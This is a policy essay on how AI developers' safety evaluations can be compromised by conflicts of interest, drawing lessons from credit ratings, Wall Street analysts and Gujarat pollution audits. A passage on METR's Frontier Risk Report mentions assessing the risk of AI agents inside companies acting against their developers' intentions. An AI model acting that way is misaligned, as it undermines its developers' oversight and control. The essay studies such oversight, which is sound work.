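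METR's work in 2026 varied widely in depth. In June it published the results of a quick pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) used the model through the same kind of interface that customers use, ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and received a little extra information from Anthropic. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the model did too well for the tasks to establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to find that limit with such tests alone.

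A month earlier METR had published a more critical review. In a February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because evidence that had appeared since the model's release also supported it.

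An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can still embarrass it in public. METR published its original review alongside a second one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what the criticism had altered. A rating agency before 2008 would hardly have published a draft explaining why a bank's case for a AAA rating was unconvincing. But METR disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning, not its conclusion, so the review gave Anthropic no reason to do anything except improve a document. The review also came out about three months after the model went on sale.

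For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions.

Access on these terms is still at the company's discretion. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Ties this close to a client would normally require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

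David Sacks had made a similar complaint about METR, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics were attacking several evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff form a "monoculture" with similar views about which risks matter. Refusing fees does not remove the influence of these ties, which could push an evaluator either way. A friend at the company might incline it towards leniency, and a shared belief that AI is extremely dangerous might incline it towards alarm.

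### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Amodei had promised to admit embedded evaluators six days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models do what their developers intend. The evaluators have employee-like access, so they can follow a model through training, watch how the company makes decisions and question staff, which earlier testers who worked through an ordinary interface could not do.

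Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation As Safety Concerns Rise* (2026) described the companies as committing the money, which is a little stronger than Anthropic's wording. Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading.

Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and to supply Claude Code, a programming tool, to tens of thousands of developers. Amodei called it "our largest ever deployment", according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). Accenture also helps its clients use Claude, so if its evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would be warning those clients about something Accenture had sold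 them.

Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation fees. If Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion, that would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Anthropic would also be reluctant to dismiss an evaluator that was one of its biggest customers, and Accenture had an alternative partner in OpenAI, with which it had made a similar deal a week before the 2025 agreement. Rating agencies had no such leverage over the banks. But the fees would matter far more to the people at Faculty who do the evaluating than to Accenture as a whole, and bargaining power doesn't help much when both sides gain from a favourable verdict.

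The law on company audits treats such side business as a problem in itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron, bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI evaluators likewise should not sell advice, or help with fixing problems, to the developers they assess. That rule might not cover Accenture's main interest, which is selling Anthropic's product to others, so a rule for AI would probably have to cover resale partnerships too.

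Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would pay for the work directly, and that it said pooled or government money would be better but did not yet exist. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what an evaluator needs, including independence, which meant holding no shares in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. The same announcement listed Accenture among the company's evaluators. Accenture's programmers work with Claude every day, so its operational independence from Anthropic seems at least open to question.

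### Who decides what the public reads

An evaluator with full access learns things that a developer has good reason to keep secret, such as the developer's training methods, and things that are merely embarrassing. The developer and the evaluator then have to agree on who decides whether a given piece of information is a legitimate secret.

In the week of the Accenture announcement, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton set conditions that developers should meet before anyone treated embedded evaluators as credible, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Radar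 Digital's summary of that story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that a METR team also had employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment and desks but kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

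The first results appeared on 5 November and show how such a right works in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

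METR had kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This partly solves the problem in Dye's model, where a reader can't tell withheld bad news from no news. Readers of METR's assessment know that something is missing and roughly what it is about. But they can't judge it themselves, so they have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Moore and colleagues would expect an evaluator's sympathies to matter most under these conditions.

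On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models of 15 July had posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The redactions did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome view, but they made that view harder for others to check, including people who think METR is too quick to see danger.

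Access and permission to publish don't guarantee a good evaluation. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat a test whose details Anthropic has removed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord under which each company would have an outside auditor. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the main steps would be for companies to put "robust internal controls"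 in place, engage an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they worked, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other. The text left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Companies were already taking some of them in some form. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

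The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed some with a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
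- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards that the auditors will presumably check. A financial auditor works from accounting rules written by others, but under the accord, as under SB 53, a company could comply by following weak standards of its own. Hiring auditors early might help if they have some say in the standards, though they would then be checking work they had helped to design. None of the deadlines applies to completing an audit or to publication.

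The hurry could also affect which auditors get the work. Evaluators have some bargaining power because six large companies are looking for auditors at once and few people are qualified. But the companies may instead turn to big consulting and accounting firms, which can supply staff quickly and often sell or use AI products themselves.

### Where AI audits resemble ratings

| | Mortgage ratings before 2008 | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
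|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The bank selling the security | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The bank | Mostly METR's donors | Anthropic, with Accenture investing as well |
| Who relies on the verdict? | Investors, many of them bound by law | Officials, customers and the public, by choice | The same |
| What can follow a bad verdict? | The bank changes the security or tries another agency | Anthropic revises its report or its safeguards, or does nothing | No rule settles this yet |

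The differences in the last two rows make the AI market less dangerous for now. A bank without a AAA grade couldn't sell to many of its usual buyers, so it had a strong reason to push for one. An AI developer can release a model whatever its evaluator concludes, so it has less reason to pressure the evaluator or look for a more lenient one.

That will change if lawmakers give the verdicts more weight, and some have begun to. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by someone financially independent of them. In a Connecticut pilot scheme, a company that passes an approved evaluation can use the result to support its defence in civil lawsuits, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Such rules make a favourable verdict more valuable, which increases the pressure on the evaluator to issue one. American regulators gave credit ratings legal weight before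 settling who should choose and pay the rating agencies, and that history suggests settling those questions first for AI evaluators.

The conflict of interest could be worse in the AI market than in the ratings market, for two reasons. First, there are very few buyers. An evaluator with six equal clients gets a sixth of its income from each, which is closer to the rating agencies' position with mortgage banks than with ordinary companies. Second, even honest evaluators are likely to disagree a lot, because nobody has settled how to measure the risks. In the example of the three rating agencies, choosing the most favourable rating helps the issuer most when the agencies disagree widely.

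Reputation should discourage lenient evaluations, since people eventually stop trusting a lenient evaluator. Credit rating agencies made this argument about themselves before 2008. Whether it holds depends partly on how likely a bad evaluation is to be exposed, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an evaluator expects $200 million in future fees from a developer and thinks a critical report would give it a 50% chance of losing them. If criticism is warranted, an honest report would then lose it $100 million on average. If it writes a favorable report instead and events expose this, it loses $1 billion of other business. With a 20% chance of exposure, the favorable report would lose it $200 million on average, so honesty is more profitable. With a 5% chance, the favorable report would lose it only $50 million, less than the honest one would. Mortgage defaults exposed bad ratings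 within a few years, but bad verdicts on rare catastrophes are much less likely to be exposed unless someone else can repeat the evaluator's work.

AI evaluators are still building their reputations, which could encourage candid assessments for a while. METR has more to gain than an established rating agency would from being known for contradicting the companies it evaluates. But a new firm that needs its first big client has an incentive to avoid contradicting that client.

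### Paid access or no access

Supporters of the current arrangements can answer that without them the public would have only the developers' word. METR's review in May found a counting error that readers of the published report probably couldn't have found. Employee-like access lets an evaluator see a model during training and hear how staff talk about it, and only developers can provide that access until someone sets up another source of money or a legal right of entry. A biased assessment is also better than none for a reader who allows for the bias. The assessor in the earlier example benefited from giving reassurance and missed half of the dangerous models, but a reader could still lower the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 11% after its all-clear.

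Readers can make that calculation only if they know about the bias and are free to adjust for it. Many buyers of AAA securities weren't free to, because their rules required them to treat AAA as safe. Others didn't know that a bank could try several agencies and publish the best result. Paid AI audits could mislead in the same way if a company labelled a product "independently evaluated" without saying who paid, what the evaluator saw or what it couldn't check. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that "insufficient evidence" should count as a proper finding, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding material.

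Paid access could also delay a better arrangement, because if every large developer has an auditor by January, legislators may feel less need to fund evaluation themselves or to decide who does it. Anthropic's position is unclear. It wrote in September that pooled or government funding would be preferable, yet its draft bill, which became public the next month, let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Anthropic may have written that part of the draft earlier, and a bill with no new public spending is easier to pass. But a ban on fees that depend on the result would have done little about the ratings failure, because the banks didn't need to pay extra for a AAA when they could take their next security to another agency.

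## Separating researchers from lobbyists inside a company

A developer's own researchers see its work all year and have better data than outside evaluators, who see it for only a few weeks or months. What the public learns from the internal researchers depends partly on which of their colleagues can hold back a result. A dispute at OpenAI over economic research made this problem public.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

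Citing four anonymous sources familiar with the matter, WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team.

Tom Cunningham, a researcher on the team, left in September 2025. According to WIRED, he described in a parting message to colleagues a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Gizmodo reported a stronger accusation, that the team was "pretty much functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm". Cunningham now works at METR.

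WIRED also obtained a memo that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent after Cunningham left. He wrote that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he said OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", so people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes and "build the solutions" as well as raise problems. A company spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous analysis, including on where disruption might arise, and that OpenAI had expanded its economic research.

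The messages show that a departing researcher saw a conflict between research and advocacy, and that a senior executive thought OpenAI's position in the industry should affect how it handled difficult findings. The claim that OpenAI held back unwelcome results depends on the anonymous sources. Kwon's argument is reasonable for a company deciding what to do about a harm. But applying it to publication would delay bad news until the company had a remedy, and developers may not be able to build one for some harms, such as job losses among translators.

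Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised OpenAI on preparing for human-level AI, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's. But for him, he wrote, "the constraints have become too much". Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers elsewhere.

Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, left in May 2026. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that she had pushed OpenAI to share data on how people use ChatGPT, though she doesn't think such data can predict who will lose a job. Tiku does not report that anyone blocked her work. Brad Carson, who chairs a political committee backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the industry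 would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so readers can't check the claim or tell whether OpenAI was among them.

Lawmakers have told researchers they want more data on jobs before acting, and AI companies are hiring the people who could supply it. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic recruited three well-known economics professors. AI companies also lobby on the same subject. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June under the heading of its Global Affairs department includes workforce and economic transition.

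### Six ways to protect a researcher

A company that wants its researchers to be able to report bad news has several tools:

- **Reporting lines.** Researchers answer to someone who isn't responsible for lobbying or sales, so the person who judges their work doesn't need it to come out a certain way.
- **Pay.** Bonuses and promotions don't depend on launching a model or on passing or defeating a bill.
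- **A right to publish.** Researchers can release a finding after a fixed period unless the company gives a reason from a short list, such as security or customers' privacy.
- **No advance review by policy staff.** Lobbyists see a paper when the public does, or too late to change it.
- **A board committee.** Directors who don't manage the company can hear an appeal against an executive's decision.
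- **Whistleblower protection.** Staff can report a danger or a broken promise without losing their jobs.

A right to publish and a separate reporting line work best together. The right to publish does little for researchers whose manager can refuse them a promotion, and a separate reporting line doesn't help if lobbyists still edit the drafts.

The companies' own documents cover only some of this. A dash in the table means the company has no known public commitment.

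| Tool | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Research institute separate from the Public Policy organisation | — | — |
| Pay | — | — | — |
| Right to publish | — | — | — |
| No advance review by policy staff | — | — | — |
| Body above the researchers | Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares and help to choose the board | Safety and Security Committee of directors, with power to delay a release | Safety councils made up of the company's own staff |
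| Whistleblower protection | Anonymous reporting of breaches of its safety framework | Published policy on raising concerns, with a hotline | Google's general ban on retaliation |

The three empty rows are the tools that would matter most to an economist with an unwelcome paper. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement* shows the usual arrangement. The scientist will study how AI affects people's well-being, learning and social connections, and will contribute to outside publications "where appropriate". The job is in the team that writes rules for how people may build and use OpenAI's products. That team is separate from lobbying but still has a stake in what such studies find.

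Anthropic has gone furthest in separating its departments, but it wants their work to connect. Its *Frontier Red Team* page has a section headed "Bridging research and policy", and on its *Economics* page, the company's economists say they produce data "to guide policy". Informing policymakers is a good use of research. The risk is that the people who choose which findings to take to Congress also start to influence which questions the researchers ask.

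In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish and had held back papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. One employee said the company had also stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because releasing it might look like an attack on a rival. If that is right, the review process protected the company's relationships as well as its products.

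California's SB 53 protects some researchers. It forbids developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. The law would probably not protect an economist whose paper on unemployment goes unpublished, because unemployment isn't a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

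In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers who had worked with outside safety groups. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, in a "significant breach of trust", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers said the outside work was part of their jobs. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an app OpenAI had not approved, to talk to an outside researcher.

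OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders can't judge who was right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid even the contact with outside evaluators that the rules allow. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out protocols for the evaluators the company was admitting, with a section on discussions with employees. Such clear permission would have been more useful before the dismissals.

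### Stock analysts and investment bankers

The best measurements of internal separation come from Wall Street. A large bank employs analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, and investment bankers, who earn fees by helping companies sell shares or merge. A company is less likely to hire a bank whose analyst has told investors to sell its stock. Regulators said that during the technology boom of the late 1990s, bankers helped decide analysts' pay and which companies the analysts covered, and implicitly promised clients favourable research.

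In 2003 and 2004, twelve firms settled with federal and state authorities and paid more than $1.4 billion. Congress's auditors describe the terms in GAO's *Securities Research* (2012). The firms had to

- put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments,
- stop basing analysts' pay on banking revenue or on bankers' opinions,
- keep bankers out of decisions about which companies to cover,
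- stop analysts from helping to win banking business, and
- restrict conversations between the two departments.

Each firm also had to hire an independent monitor and certify within five years that it was complying. Stock exchanges and the industry's own regulator adopted similar but generally looser rules for other firms.

Recommendations did become less optimistic. At one point in 2000, analysts issued 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell", and by June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1. However, the decline began in mid-2000, when technology shares were collapsing and the first new rules were almost two years away, so analysts might have become less optimistic even without the rules.

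A better test compares analysts who cover the same stock. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) describes a study that measured how far each analyst's recommendation was from the median for that stock between 1998 and 2009. Before the settlement, analysts were more favourable than their peers when their bank did business with the company. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81% at the twelve sanctioned firms, and it had disappeared by 2009. Most of the bias that remained after the settlement came from analysts who had worked there before it, and new recruits showed none.

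At other large banks, which had only the industry-wide rules, the bias stayed strong among both old and new analysts. Larocque and her co-authors conclude that investigation and punishment changed behaviour at the twelve firms, and that the general rules had little effect. But the twelve firms were also under stricter rules than the other banks, so the study can't fully separate the effect of those rules from the effect of the fines.

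Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, were more encouraging on one point. They found that a business tie no longer made a favourable recommendation more likely, though their data ended in 2004 and Larocque's study counted more kinds of business as a tie. But they also found that analysts with ties were still reluctant to criticise, and that investors learned less from recommendations as a whole than before. Many firms had replaced five grades with three, which leaves analysts fewer ways to express a view. GAO reviewed four studies of how much investors learned from changes in recommendations. Three found that they learned the same or less than before, and one found that they learned more.

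Analysts then found another way to signal their favourites, by naming "top picks" among the stocks they rated "buy". Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 of these picks. The picks were more likely than other "buy" stocks to be shares in banking clients, yet they were also better investments on average. Professional investors, unlike ordinary ones, could tell the good picks from the bad, partly because they could talk to the analysts.

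The separation between analysts and bankers was never complete. At one firm, the system meant to block electronic messages between them failed for nearly nine months. Several people told GAO that analysts still had a reason to please bankers, because analysts' pay could depend on the whole firm's profits.

The settlement's remaining special terms ended after the SEC agreed in December 2025 to drop them and a court approved (SEC, 2025). Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. He says FINRA's Rule 2241 bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and applies to more than 250 firms that the settlement never covered. Unlike the settlement, the rule does not require a chaperone for every conversation between bankers and analysts.

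Arthur Levitt, the former SEC chairman, objected that dropping the terms might corrupt analysts again. Cook replies that the settlement didn't stop analysts at several of the twelve firms from improperly seeking business in a proposed 2014 share offering, and that FINRA punished them under its own rules. Larocque's results partly support Levitt, because they suggest that industry-wide rules alone did little. But the study covered earlier rules and ended six years before FINRA introduced its current rule.

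### Medical and sales staff at drug companies

Drug companies keep a similar separation between sales representatives, who promote a drug, and medical staff, who answer doctors' scientific questions. The separation matters most for unapproved uses, which companies may not promote even though doctors may prescribe the drug for them. Representatives are supposed to pass questions about these uses to the medical department. In 2003 the US health department's inspector general also advised companies to take decisions about research and education grants away from sales and marketing.

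A company can give its scientific and sales staff different job titles and still use both to sell, as a case involving the epilepsy drug Neurontin shows. David Franklin joined the drug's maker, a division of Warner-Lambert, as a medical liaison in 1996. He soon left and sued, alleging that the company used its liaisons to promote Neurontin for conditions it wasn't approved to treat. Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to illegal promotion in 2004 and paid $430 million. Doctors had reason to trust a liaison more than a salesman, which made the liaisons more useful for selling. AI companies could misuse researchers in the same way by sending them to brief legislators, who may trust a scientist more than a lobbyist.

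### Telling the audience about the conflict

Separating departments is expensive and awkward, so organisations often disclose the conflict instead and leave the audience to allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure on 147 students. Advisers examined jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, up close and suggested a value to other students, who saw each jar briefly from a distance and then guessed. The guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high, and half of those had to disclose this incentive.

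| | Adviser paid for an accurate guess | Adviser paid for a high guess, not disclosed | Adviser paid for a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 higher. The guessers did move further from it, but only by about another $2.50, so they ended up making larger errors than if nobody had told them about the conflict. (Their average guess looks almost perfect only because students tended to undervalue the jars and their high and low errors cancelled out.)

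Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. In economists' models such as Crawford and Sobel's, listeners who know an adviser's incentives discount the advice by the right amount, but the students in this experiment didn't discount it enough.

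Later experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect or listeners could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and object that the advisers could give plainly false advice, so listeners could catch them lying. Most conflicted experts give advice that might be right, and often believe it. The objection is good, though Cain is defending his own earlier result.

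*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that disclosure helped when advisers could avoid a conflict of interest. The advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and listeners saw only a corner of it. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure backfired again, increasing their average overstatement from 29 dots to 92. In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted deal, but only 33% did if they would have to reveal it. Disclosure also raised the share of listeners who guessed correctly from 14% to 35%.

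A developer can stop its lobbyists from editing research, even though it can't avoid the main conflict, which is that it sells the model it is testing. That conflict is already well known, so another sentence about it in a system card would probably achieve little. If every paper had to state which departments had reviewed it and whether any had asked for changes, companies might keep policy staff out of the process so that they could report having done so. Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that this kind of disclosure is more useful than a general warning, although students and alumni playing for $10 have much less at stake than a company with billions at risk.

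### When both departments answer to one chief executive

Each of the sanctioned banks also had one chief executive over its analysts and bankers, yet the bias still fell, so separation can help even under a single boss. But the banks had just paid heavy fines, had independent monitors, and needed a court's approval to change the settlement terms. Their analysts' work was also easy to compare, because several banks covered the same stock. Only OpenAI's researchers can study all of ChatGPT's records, so outsiders can't measure their bias by comparing their findings with those of rival researchers.

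Separation at AI companies has mostly been voluntary, and executives can reverse it by reorganising a department, as OpenAI did with Brundage's team. Executives are also more closely involved in both risk assessment and lobbying than a bank's chief executive is in a single stock recommendation, and separate reporting lines cannot divide the two jobs when one person does both. Under the safety framework that Anthropic published in October 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. Amodei has also drafted legislative text himself, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his answer to a critic of the company's leaked bill.

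Putting researchers and lobbyists in separate departments doesn't remove the conflict created by owning company stock. If a researcher owns $5 million of stock, a finding that lowers the share price by 10% costs that researcher $500,000, no matter who approves their bonus. Anthropic says outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, a standard its own researchers would fail if they hold shares. Paying risk researchers entirely in cash would help, but the company would have to offer a lot of cash to compete with other employers.

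Internal separation can still deal with more ordinary pressure, such as a lobbyist asking for a gentler summary or a manager postponing a paper until after a vote. It does much less about a chief executive's known preferences, which staff can act on without being told. It will also leave legislators with worse information if policy staff never talk to researchers. A compromise based on the banks' rules would let researchers explain their findings to lobbyists but bar lobbyists from seeing drafts, choosing topics or commenting on anyone's pay.

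Developers could make a rule against lobbyists reading researchers' drafts harder to abandon by writing it into their safety frameworks. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, and requires it to publish and justify any material change. A company that dropped the rule would then have to explain publicly why it was letting lobbyists read the drafts. The law doesn't require developers to adopt the rule, though, and the prospect of a fine gives them a reason not to adopt it.

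## Outside evaluators the company does not choose

An AI company can overrule its own researchers, and it can replace an outside evaluator whose findings it dislikes. It would have less control if someone else chose and paid the evaluator. The best evidence that this changes what evaluators report comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have a private firm audit them every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report.

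The system worked badly anyway. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on, and factory owners went to court to end the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up.

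Duflo and her co-authors tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the factories for new rules, which applied for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
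- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the colleges' readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories hired auditors as before. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated some readings at those factories too, which the auditors did not expect.

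At the factories that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of chimneys emitted more dust than the law allowed, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of their dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

Under the new rules, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the assigned auditors' dust readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

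In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more violations at factories it was assigned than at factories that had hired it, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

Pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap. Capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

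The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator, made nearly all the cuts. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit. So honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to punish it. AI developers would have little such reason to respond to an honest evaluation if a bad result had no consequences.

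### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution at the assigned factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. But accuracy pay began at every assigned factory at the same time, so something else that changed that year might explain the rise.

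Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules depended on each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the numbers. If factories choose their auditors, auditors can win work by being known as lenient, even with checks. This makes sense, but the experiment didn't test whether each rule works without the others, so it doesn't show what would happen if a legislature adopted random assignment without repeat readings.

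The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and her co-authors estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.

AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution audits. Chimney dust has a legal limit and is measured with a standard instrument, so a second team can show that the first was wrong. A second team can rerun a fixed set of hacking tests on an AI model, but nobody has agreed how high a score is too high, and much of an evaluator's work is judgement. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. If there were only three qualified AI evaluators in the world, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of being randomly assigned its favourite.

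Learning how a frontier developer works takes months, so randomly assigning a new evaluator every year is wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases. This saves money but gives the evaluator and the company more time to become friendly.

### Who approves evaluators

Accountants have the most developed licensing system. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work and fines them. The Act also limits what auditors may sell to their audit clients, but they can still sell most tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.

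The board does not choose auditors, so the company still hires and pays its own. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress declined.

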